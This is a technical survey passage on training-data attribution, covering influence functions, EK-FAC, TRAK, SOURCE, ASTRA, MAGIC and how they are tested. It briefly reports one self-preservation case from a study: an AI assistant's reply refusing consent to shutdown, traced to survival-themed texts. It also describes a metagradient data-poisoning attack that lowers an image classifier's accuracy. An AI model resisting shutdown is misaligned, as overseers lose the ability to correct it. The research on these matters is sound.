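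The standard method for finding mislabelled examples uses self-influence, the predicted rise in an example's own loss when it is removed from training. Koh and Liang tried it with logistic regression on 4,147 emails after flipping 10% of the spam labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first restored the correct labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss or choosing at random. Bae and colleagues ran a similar test on a two-layer network, using a tenth of MNIST with random labels on 10% of the images. Ranking images by the PBRF found over 80% of the mislabelled ones among the first 20% inspected, and influence functions also did much better than random inspection. Bae and colleagues did not compare either method with ranking by training loss, so their experiment does not show that influence functions are needed to find mislabelled examples when the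 model is a neural network.

Checking the PBRF also takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, since each test starts from the trained parameters. Researchers later used it as a standard for testing influence estimates in large language models. It is still used to justify the damped formula. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) relies on it when using influence scores to choose texts for steering a language model's internal activations.

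But a developer deciding whether to drop a data source wants to know how the model would have turned out without it. For the model with two training examples, the PBRF predicts no change, although retraining from scratch changes the prediction on the test input from 1 to 0. In the MNIST tests, the estimates that closely matched the PBRF had no detectable relationship with the results of retraining from scratch.

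Those tests compared individual runs, so they don't show whether the damped formula predicts the average over many seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that unrolling predicted that average on the concrete data.

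## Large networks: approximating the curvature

The damped influence formula requires solving $(G + \lambda I)s = v$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $v$ is the gradient of the output being explained. Stochastic estimation can do this without storing $G$, but Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. It also has to start again for every new output.

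Three methods do most of their heavy computation once per trained model and then reuse the results. EK-FAC replaces $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert. TRAK compresses the gradients so that the matrix is small. SOURCE approximates unrolling instead of the influence formula, using EK-FAC for the curvature.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. A layer whose weight matrix maps 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has a million rows and a million columns. Storing those $10^{12}$ numbers takes 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

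EK-FAC first ignores all curvature that links weights in different layers. This leaves one block per layer, which can be inverted separately. But a 4-terabyte block is still far too large, so EK-FAC also compresses the blocks.

The compression relies on the form of a layer's gradient. Let $a$ be the inputs to the layer for one example, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight in row $r$ and column $c$ multiplies input $c$ and adds the result to output $r$, so its gradient is $g_r a_c$. For squared error and cross-entropy, $G$ is the average product of pairs of such gradients, if one computes them with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions. An older method, K-FAC, replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

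$$\mathbb{E}[g_r g_{r'}\, a_c a_{c'}] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_r g_{r'}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_c a_{c'}].$$

This approximation would be exact if the layer's inputs were statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The averages on the right form two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, $S$ for the gradients and $A$ for the inputs. The approximate block is their Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which contains every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$. Together, $A$ and $S$ take up 8 megabytes.

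The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are also easy to find, because each combines one eigenvector of $A$ with one of $S$. In K-FAC, the corresponding eigenvalue is the product of the two factors' eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues again. For each of the million directions $u_m$, it computes the average squared gradient along that direction:

$$\Lambda_m = \mathbb{E}\big[(u_m^{\top}\,\nabla \ell)^2\big].$$

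The million new eigenvalues bring the storage to 12 megabytes, about 300,000 times less than the full block.

Suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $g$ are both 2 for one example and both 0 for another. The true curvature is the average of $(ga)^2$, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of $g^2$ by the average of $a^2$ and gets 2 × 2 = 4. EK-FAC corrects this by averaging the squared gradient directly, which gives 8. In a larger layer, the refitted eigenvalues give the right curvature along each chosen direction, but those directions may not be eigenvectors of the true curvature.

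Solving the damped equation now only requires writing $v$ in the eigenvector basis, dividing each component by $\Lambda_m + \lambda$, and converting the result back. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues depend only on the trained model, so they can be reused for every output.

Convolutional layers require further assumptions because they apply the same weights at every position in an image, which makes their gradient a sum over positions. EK-FAC treats the derivatives at different positions as uncorrelated and their statistics as the same across the image (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*). These assumptions are doubtful, since neighbouring parts of a photograph usually resemble one another.

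In their review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than stochastic estimation in large models. However, their error bound assumes that EK-FAC finds the true eigenvectors of $G$, so it leaves out the errors from ignoring links between layers and from treating inputs and gradients as independent.

### TRAK

TRAK makes the matrix smaller by reducing the number of parameters. Park and colleagues approximate the network as a logistic regression, for which the influence formula works well.

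Let $f(z;\theta)$ be the log-odds that a classifier gives to the correct label of example $z$. Near the trained parameters $\theta^s$, a first-order expansion gives

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^s) + \nabla f(z;\theta^s)^{\top}(\theta - \theta^s).$$

The right side is linear in $\theta$, so the approximated network is a logistic regression whose features are the entries of each example's gradient $\nabla f$, with a fixed offset for each example. Its training loss is convex, but it cannot learn new features because the gradients stay fixed at their values at $\theta^s$.

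The number of features still equals the number of parameters in the network. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ columns, where $k$ is usually in the thousands, to get $k$ features $\phi(z) = P^{\top}\nabla f(z;\theta^s)$. With ten million parameters and $k = 4{,}000$, this reduces the matrix to be inverted from $10^{14}$ entries to 16 million. Random projection approximately preserves dot products between gradients, with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the product of the gradients' lengths, or 1.6% here.

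The score of training example $i$ for the output on $z$ is then

$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ has one row of features for each training example and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. This is the influence formula for logistic regression without the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ in the Hessian. Park and colleagues derive it from the Newton step, but drop the leverage correction.

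The features come from one training run, so they depend on its random seed. TRAK repeats the calculation for several trained models and averages the results. This makes it better suited to predicting an average over seeds than the outcome of one run.

Projection preserves individual dot products better than it preserves the inverse of a matrix, because inversion magnifies small errors in tiny eigenvalues. A network can have millions of directions with low curvature, and $k$ random dimensions can only represent mixtures of them.

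### SOURCE

EK-FAC and TRAK use the final parameters as if they were a minimum. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on unrolling, uses parameters from several points in training. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, whereas exact unrolling follows every step.

Let segment $\ell$ have $K_\ell$ steps of size $\eta_\ell$, average Gauss-Newton matrix $G_\ell$ and average gradient $g_\ell$ for the example in question. Within a segment, the sum over steps becomes the geometric series from the earlier section, which has a closed form. If the steps are small, it is approximately

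$$r_\ell = \big(I - e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell G_\ell}\big)\,G_\ell^{-1} g_\ell.$$

Each later segment $m$ shrinks this effect by a factor $S_m = e^{-\eta_m K_m G_m}$. With the loss averaged over $n$ examples, the derivative of the final parameters is therefore approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L S_{L-1} \cdots S_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell.$$

For example, suppose training has two segments, each with 500 steps of size 0.1. In one direction, the curvature is 0.1 in the first segment and 0.01 in the second, and the gradient is 1 throughout. The first segment contributes about 9.9. The second reduces this to 61% of its value, or about 6, and adds about 39, for a total of 45. The undamped influence formula uses only the final curvature and gives 100.

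SOURCE also works when training happens in stages. In the earlier example of a parameter trained first towards 1 and then towards 3, the second stage shrinks the effect of the first almost to zero, so SOURCE correctly predicts that skipping the first stage would barely change the result.

EK-FAC supplies the eigenvectors and eigenvalues for each segment. Bae and colleagues used only six checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) in their experiments.

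SOURCE does not account for changes in curvature within a segment, or for any correlation between the curvature and the example's gradient. It also averages over the order of the data, so it describes a typical run rather than one particular run. Because the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, none of the factors $S_m$ can enlarge an earlier effect, so SOURCE cannot reproduce cases where negative curvature in the true Hessian makes the effects of early steps grow.

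### LDS results

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data and fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output from the examples it was trained on. Datamodels predict the results of retraining well but require a lot of computation. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and BERT trained on QNLI, TRAK could match their LDS with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. The influence function methods in the comparison scored considerably lower.

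Wang and colleagues tested EK-FAC and SOURCE in a common set-up. They drew 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data, and trained models on each subset with several seeds. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. They averaged the LDS over 100 test examples. For the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, influence functions with EK-FAC had an LDS of only 0.25.

Ranking methods by LDS scores from different papers would be a mistake. Noise between seeds limits how high the LDS can go, and averaging over more models raises that limit. Bae and colleagues trained between 5 and 100 models per subset, depending on the task, so a score of 0.6 could be close to the limit in one test and well below it in another.

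The scores also depend on the fraction of data removed. Removing half the data makes the retrained models differ more, so the differences are easier to detect, but it also takes the straight-line prediction further from the weights where it is exact. Two other factors are how many models the researchers averaged for the prediction and which output they measured. Wang and colleagues used the margin for the correct class in classification and the absolute error in regression. Only scores from the same retrained models and test examples can be compared directly.

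### Solving the equation more accurately

The low score on CIFAR-10 could mean that the damped influence formula predicts the wrong thing, or that EK-FAC computes it inaccurately. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by solving the equation more accurately with the same formula and damping.

Their algorithm, ASTRA, begins with the EK-FAC solution and repeatedly corrects it. Let $P$ be the EK-FAC approximation to $G$, and let $\tilde G_k$ be the Gauss-Newton matrix computed on a random batch of examples. With step size $\alpha$ and a damping constant $\tilde\lambda$ for $P$, the update is

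$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k + \lambda I)s_k - v\big].$$

The bracketed expression measures how far $s_k$ is from solving the equation for that batch. Its average over batches is zero only at the exact solution, so an error in $P$ affects the method's speed but not its target.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and the damped curvature is 2, but EK-FAC estimates it as 4. If $v = 1$, the correct solution is 0.5 and EK-FAC gives 0.25. With a step size of 1 and no batch noise, ASTRA produces 0.375, then 0.4375, halving the error each time.

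Ordinary stochastic estimation also approaches the exact solution, but it uses the same step size in every direction. The step must be small enough for the most curved direction, so progress in nearly flat directions is slow. Stopping early acts like extra damping and suppresses those flat directions. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale the steps, and it usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

ASTRA improved the LDS in almost all tests, which included regression, image classification and GPT-2. With one trained model, influence functions computed with ASTRA often scored around 0.5, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Some of that gain may come from averaging, but ASTRA also did better with a single model in most tests.

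Wang and colleagues then tested which directions matter by computing influence on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST using only directions whose EK-FAC eigenvalues were above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. Leaving out the low-curvature directions reduced the LDS considerably. Stochastic estimation solved the high-curvature part quickly, but the LDS kept rising as the solution improved in flatter directions. An approximation can therefore get the largest eigenvalues right and still predict retraining badly.

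Poor inversion therefore explains much of the ResNet-9's shortfall, but not why the scores stop near 0.6. Noise in the retrained models accounts for some of the remaining gap, and extrapolating to the removal of half the data probably accounts for more. The formula also describes only a small movement around one trained model, however accurately one solves it. The larger gain from averaging fits this explanation, since averaging reduces the dependence on any one minimum. On Fashion-MNIST, accurate inversion brought a much clearer benefit when Wang and colleagues also averaged over models.

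### Influence functions with 52 billion parameters

EK-FAC made it possible to apply influence functions to large language models. Grosse and colleagues computed them for models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest previous application had been to vision transformers with 300 million.

With EK-FAC, most of the computation goes into the gradients of the training texts. Finding the most influential text for one answer requires the gradient of every candidate, and a pretraining dataset is enormous. Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for dozens of queries at once. They also used a keyword search (TF-IDF) to select texts that share distinctive words with the query. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some texts that were more influential than those they found.

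In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the assistant's reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a science-fiction scene about a ship's computer whose crew is about to leave it behind and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model's influences seemed to follow the theme of survival rather than the wording. However, reversing the order of key phrases reduced influence almost to zero, which is surprising if the model had learned the underlying fact.

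These patterns are suggestive, but nobody removed the texts and retrained the model to check them. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, which describes a small change around the trained parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as stochastic estimation and much faster. They left open how well the PBRF describes training itself, and they expected to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal workings. The ASTRA results are another reason for caution, because stochastic estimation can be far from the exact solution if it stops too early.

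The calculations covered only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out those of the attention layers. They also used pretrained models, although the assistant in the shutdown example had been fine-tuned.

Computing power is now less of an obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a compressed version of EK-FAC to score 512 training texts for a 110-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors. Retraining such a model to check the scores would take far more computation, so researchers have tested influence estimates on smaller models, usually by repeating only a short final stage of training.

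### Deleting and reweighting fine-tuning examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence scores could be used to change a language model's behaviour. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Their four models had between one and seven billion parameters.

They used EK-FAC to estimate how each fine-tuning example affected the probability of suitable abstention responses to 300 questions. They ranked the examples by this estimate and selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end. They deleted these examples or doubled their weight, then fine-tuned the original model again with the data in the same order. If the estimates were right, doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples should have made the model abstain more often, and deleting them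 should have made it abstain less often.

The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes had the wrong sign. With other weights, the change in behaviour was not consistently related to the size of the change in weight. Luo and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which examples selected by influence often did little better than randomly selected ones.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the responses with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with direct answers. These effects were considerably larger than those of rewriting random examples. The influence scores had therefore identified examples relevant to abstention, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of reweighting those examples.

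This is a demanding test of influence functions, because EK-FAC estimated the change in the log-probability of particular responses, while the main measure was how often the model abstained in its own answers. A response can become more probable without becoming the one that the model gives. The result therefore shows that the predictions were a poor guide to changing the behaviour by deletion or reweighting, but not how accurately EK-FAC predicted the changes in log-probability.

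Liu and colleagues report a more successful use of data selection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions and measured how well it predicted summaries of conversations. At every step, they took the dot product of each training example's gradient with the gradient on a conversation summary, and dropped the half of the batch with the lowest values. When they selected examples separately for each layer, the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.11, compared with 6.31 when they used all the data.

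However, this method uses no curvature, so its success is not evidence for the influence formula. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare it with dropping examples at random, which might have helped too, because training on all the instructions gradually made the model worse at predicting the summaries.

### Replaying a short training run

Liu and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test that compares predicted and actual losses directly. They trained three pretrained language models for 16 more steps each on 512 short texts from WikiText-2, then repeated this training 50 times, removing one randomly chosen text each time. They kept everything else the same, including the starting parameters and the order of the remaining texts, so there was very little noise between runs. For each of 64 validation texts, they computed the rank correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes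 in loss, and averaged the results.

The table shows some of the results. Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, follows the updates of AdamW, the optimiser used in this test, instead of inverting a curvature matrix. The smaller version uses ten random samples of 8,192 weights from each layer and averages the scores. A dash means the calculation exceeded the memory or disk limits.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
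|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled weights | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85 | – | – |

These correlations are for single removals in one fixed run, so they are not comparable with the LDS values. They do show that EK-FAC scores contain information about the effect of removing a text, even in a model with seven billion parameters. The correlations are well above zero even though Liu and colleagues chose the removed texts at random, without favouring those with large predicted effects.

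AdamW-influence did better on all three models, which suggests that the formula's target matters here. After only 16 steps, the models are unlikely to be near a minimum of the loss on the new texts. The formula can then give the flattest directions too much weight relative to the others, as in the earlier table of multipliers. AdamW also rescales the gradients, which the formula ignores. Solving the equation more accurately would not fix either problem.

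The test does not show exactly how much of the error comes from the target, because Liu and colleagues did not include a more accurate solver such as ASTRA. Changing the EK-FAC calculation made little difference on GPT-2, where the full version, the compressed version and another library's implementation all scored between 0.66 and 0.70. On OLMo-3, compression lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30, so the quality of the curvature approximation still matters. But even the full version scored far below AdamW-influence, which reached 0.63 with a sample of the weights.

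SOURCE beat EK-FAC on GPT-2 but did worse on Qwen2.5, where it also took almost eight hours to score the 64 validation texts. So dividing a training run into segments, as SOURCE does, does not always help, even when the run is far from a minimum. The two highest correlations on GPT-2 came from methods that followed every update: AdamW-influence with all weights (0.85) and MAGIC (0.83), which differentiates the entire training run.

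## Differentiating the whole training run: image classifiers and fine-tuned language models

Unrolling a training run backwards gives the exact influences of all the training examples on one measurement at once. But it needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all is impractical for a large model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that avoids storing them all. Ilyas and Engstrom then used REPLAY to compute influence functions exactly, in a method they call MAGIC.

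### Walking backwards through training

Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters after $k$ of $K$ training steps, and let $\Delta_k$ be the gradient of the measurement with respect to $\theta_k$. It shows how much the final output would change if someone nudged the parameters at that point and let the rest of training run as before. After the last step no training remains, so the walk starts from the ordinary gradient of the measurement:

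$$\Delta_K = \nabla \phi(\theta_K).$$

Each step back then takes two calculations. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, example $i$ affects the output through step $k$ by

$$-\eta\,\Delta_{k+1}^{\top}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_k)$$

if it is in the batch for that step, and by zero otherwise. The gradient for the previous point in training is

$$\Delta_k = (I - \eta H_k)\,\Delta_{k+1},$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. The influence $I_i$ is the sum of the example's contributions over all the steps.

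This computes the same sum as unrolling but multiplies the factors in the opposite order. It carries a single vector backward from the measurement to the start of training, however many training examples there are, and needs only products of a Hessian with that vector.

People usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Those averages affect later steps, so the state at each step of the walk has to include them as well as the parameters. $\Delta_k$ then has an entry for every number in the state.

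Engstrom and colleagues use the term metagradient for the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to any choice made before training. When the choice is the weights on the training examples, the metagradient is the influence function. The choice could also be the learning rate, to which the formula from implicit differentiation does not apply because the learning rate doesn't appear in the loss.

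### A run of two steps

Suppose a model has one parameter, $t$, and two training examples. Example A has the loss $-t$, and example B has the loss $t^4/4 - t^2/2$, the curve with two minima from the earlier section. Training starts at $t = 0$ and takes two steps of size 0.5, with both examples in each batch. The measurement is the final value of $t$.

The gradient of A is always −1, and the gradient of B is $t^3 - t$. The first step therefore goes from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5 the gradients add up to −1.375, so the second step ends at 1.1875.

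The backward walk starts with a gradient of 1, because the measurement is $t$ itself.

| Step | $t$ before the step | Gradient arriving from later steps | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Gradient passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 1.125 |
| First | 0 | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 0 | 1.6875 |
| Total | | | 1.0625 | 0.1875 | |

The gradient grows during the backward pass because the curvature is negative at both points, so a small change to $t$ early in the run has a larger effect than the same change near the end.

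This run is short enough to check. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the final value is

$$w_A + \tfrac{1}{4}w_A w_B - \tfrac{1}{16}w_A^3 w_B,$$

and its derivatives at weight 1 are 1.0625 and 0.1875, as in the table. The formula from implicit differentiation, evaluated at the final $t$, gives 0.31 for A and −0.15 for B, which has the wrong sign.

An exact derivative can still give a wrong prediction. Without B, the prediction is 1.1875 − 0.1875 = 1, which is correct. Without A, the prediction is 0.125, but $t$ actually stays at 0. Because the derivative is exact, the whole error of 0.125 comes from extrapolation.

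### Recomputing states instead of storing them

Automatic differentiation software normally stores the intermediate results of every operation until it has worked back through them. Doing this for an entire training run would take terabytes even for a small model on MNIST, according to Engstrom and colleagues. Storing only the state at the start of each step takes far less space, but still too much for a large model. With Adam, each state holds three numbers per parameter, so a model with two billion parameters needs 24 gigabytes per step at four bytes per number, or 24 terabytes for a thousand steps.

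REPLAY discards most of the states and recomputes them when they are needed. This works only if training is deterministic, with the data order and every other random choice fixed, so that restarting from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps. REPLAY can train once and save the state at every hundredth step. It then returns to step 900, trains to the end again and saves every tenth state. From step 990 it repeats the last ten steps and saves every state. The backward walk covers those ten steps, and then REPLAY deletes their states and repeats steps 980 to 990. It continues until the backward walk reaches the start of the run.

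Engstrom and colleagues report that differentiating a training run of $T$ steps, with $k$ segments at each level, takes $1 + \log_k T$ runs of the training algorithm and requires storing on the order of $k\log_k T$ states. For 1,000 steps and ten segments, that means four runs and about 30 stored states instead of 1,000.

An older idea, reversible learning, recovers each state by running the optimiser in reverse instead of saving it. But even simple stochastic gradient descent is not reversible, and rounding errors cause problems for reversible optimisers.

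Besides storage, the backward walk needs a lot of computation. Every training step contains a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss, so differentiating the step means taking a backward pass through that backward pass. This needs two to three times as many operations as the original pass. It also doesn't benefit from the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training, and the current implementation needs higher-precision arithmetic than many training runs use.

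### MAGIC's predictions

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and predicted its loss on 50 test images. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for four epochs on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia and predicted its loss on 50 other passages. The largest model was Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 270,000 instructions and tested it on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For Gemma they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them.

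For each model, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods, EK-FAC and TRAK. On Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

The predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, which the LDS does not measure. The predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

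MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, as one would expect of a straight-line prediction.

### The remaining error

MAGIC computes the true derivative, and the test fixes the seed to remove noise between seeds. Apart from rounding, any remaining error must come from extrapolating with a straight line. The high scores at 1% therefore show that a straight line can describe a deep network's dependence on its training data well, at least for small random removals in these runs.

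*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* measured the remaining error more thoroughly in 2026. The researchers computed exact influences for 500 test queries (the outputs to explain) on each of two models, and retrained 300 models for each removal fraction. One model was a ResNet-9 with ten million parameters, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The other was a language model with 92 million parameters, pretrained and then fine-tuned on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Only the fine-tuning data counted as training data for the language model.

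| Model | Training steps differentiated | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 256 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Removing five times as much data clearly hurts the predictions for the image classifier but not for the language model. This may be because the two models' parameters move different distances during training. The language model took only 256 steps, with a peak learning rate 120 times smaller than in its pretraining, so its parameters probably stayed in a region where they depended almost linearly on the weights. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate and the length of the run govern the error of the first-order expansion. They studied methods that follow the training path with less computation and left MAGIC for future work, but their finding would fit this case too. The two models also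 differ in architecture, optimiser and data, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

Exact influences also worked for queries on which the training data had very little effect. On CIFAR-10, the overall size of the influences varied between test images by more than eight orders of magnitude, but the LDS at 1% was still 0.88 for the quarter of images with the smallest influences, compared with 0.92 for the quarter with the largest.

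However, these tests used only random subsets. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 rarely contains many images of the same unusual object, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the derivative predicts the effect of removing near-duplicates or all of one author's work. In logistic regression, where the derivative was also exact, groups of similar examples produced the largest errors.

### One fixed run and smooth training

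MAGIC is a single-model attribution method, so its predictions hold only for the seed of the original run. In the 2026 tests, a removed example kept its place in the batch with its loss multiplied by zero, so the other examples stayed at the same steps. This avoids one of the problems that Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified, but it is a narrower test than ordinary training on a smaller dataset.

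Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the training weights changes the metagradient only a little. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of these procedures were often infinite. Adam is one cause, because it divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore added a small constant under the root. For image classifiers, the helpful changes included wider layers and a smaller scale for the network's final output. These changes can reduce accuracy a little, although the smoothest classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues tried were still almost as accurate as the best.

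Finding a smooth version of a training procedure can take work. As a simpler alternative, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. In their experience, this was enough to make the rest of the run smooth. However, MAGIC then ignores any effect the data had during those steps. This hardly matters for a fine-tuned model, because the question is usually about the fine-tuning data. It matters more when the question is what a model learned from its pretraining data.

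### Is the comparison with earlier methods fair?

Testing with a fixed seed favours MAGIC over methods such as TRAK, because MAGIC computes the derivative of the exact run being tested, while those methods are better suited to predicting an average over seeds.

On CIFAR-10 this could explain a good part of the gap. Figures from Vary and colleagues imply that even a perfect predictor of the average would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with single runs of a small classifier. That limit doesn't carry over exactly. Fixing the seed removes any part of its effect that is the same for every subset, which would raise the limit, but removing only 1% of the data makes the differences between subsets small, which would lower it. An LDS of 0.25 may therefore be better than it looks next to 0.96.

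The objection explains less of the result for Gemma-2B. Vary and colleagues found much less variation between seeds for BERT and GPT-2. Based on their figures, a perfect predictor of the average could score about 0.85 or more on those models. If the fine-tuning of Gemma was similarly stable, accurate predictions of the average from EK-FAC and TRAK should have scored well above chance. Their failure may have more to do with the short run, since fine-tuning often stops far from a minimum. But EK-FAC came much closer to MAGIC on GPT-2 in the 16-step test by Liu and colleagues, which also fixed the run.

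A fairer comparison would also test MAGIC on the average over seeds. In principle one could average its predictions over many runs, but Ilyas and Engstrom did not test this. Influences from a single run could be a poor substitute for that average, because Lee and colleagues found that scores from different runs were almost unrelated in their small language models.

There is some indirect evidence that metagradients from many runs can together capture effects that carry over to new runs. Engstrom and colleagues used them to lower an image classifier's accuracy by altering 2.5% of its CIFAR-10 training images. At each iteration they trained a new model with new initial parameters and a new data order, then adjusted the pixels of the altered images in the direction that would raise the loss. After hundreds of iterations, the accuracy of newly trained models had fallen from 92% to 78%, while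 the best previous attack lowered it by less than one point. The altered images also lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained in the standard, non-smooth way, from 92.8% to 82.6%. The experiment shows that the derivatives held information that applied beyond individual runs, but they were taken with respect to pixels rather than the weights of training examples, so it doesn't show that averaged influences predict the effect of removing examples.

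Which test matters depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a certain answer needs the fixed-seed prediction. A developer choosing data for the next model will train it with a different seed, and perhaps a different architecture, so the average is more useful.

### The cost of each query

One backward walk takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it explains only one measurement. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and Engstrom needed about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. EK-FAC and TRAK are faster when there are many queries, because they can reuse most of their work, while MAGIC needs a new walk for each query. Explaining 500 outputs separately with MAGIC would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

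Retraining a model without one subset of the data shows how removing that subset affects every output. A single backward pass through the training run instead predicts how removing any subset would affect one output. For a developer who only wants to know the effect of removing one particular data source, retraining without it is more accurate and takes less compute.

Some applications need only a single measurement. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, used MAGIC to decide which tasks human operators should demonstrate next to a robot. They differentiated the robot policy's total loss on a small set of demonstrations from the place where the robot would work. The resulting influence of each training demonstration showed whether more of the same kind would help. Each round of data collection needed only one walk, but the total does not reveal which demonstrations in the target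 set benefited. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, released what they describe as the first open-source implementation of MAGIC.

### Sharing replays between queries

Because differentiation is linear, a single backward walk can start from a weighted sum of any number of queries' gradients, with any weights, and it returns the sum of their influences with the same weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* uses this to estimate the influences for many queries from a smaller number of walks, which it calls replays.

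Suppose two training examples have influences (3, 1) on one query and (1, 3) on another. A replay for the sum of the two queries returns (4, 4). The best estimate for each query that is a multiple of (4, 4) is (2, 2), which has the right average but loses the difference between the two examples. A second replay with a different combination of the queries would recover the influences on both exactly.

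Finding the right multiple for each query also requires the dot product of its unknown influences with the measured ones. A single forward pass through training gives the change in the parameters when the training weights change in proportion to the measured influences. Multiplying that change by each query's gradient gives the dot product for that query. Each replay therefore needs one additional forward pass, however many queries there are.

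The choice of combinations depends on which errors matter. MAGE, the first of two methods in the paper, is designed to minimize the total squared error. It computes how the queries' gradients overlap and replays the combinations that account for most of their total size. On CIFAR-10 this works well for only a minority of queries. In a set of 1,000 test images, the quarter with the largest influences held 99% of the total squared size, so errors in the other three quarters hardly affect the total error.

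The LDS weights every query equally, however small its influences. SPELL therefore uses the estimates from earlier replays to scale the queries to roughly equal size, then chooses combinations in a similar way. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | Language model, 50 replays | Language model, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
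| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Ideal combinations, chosen using the exact influences | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

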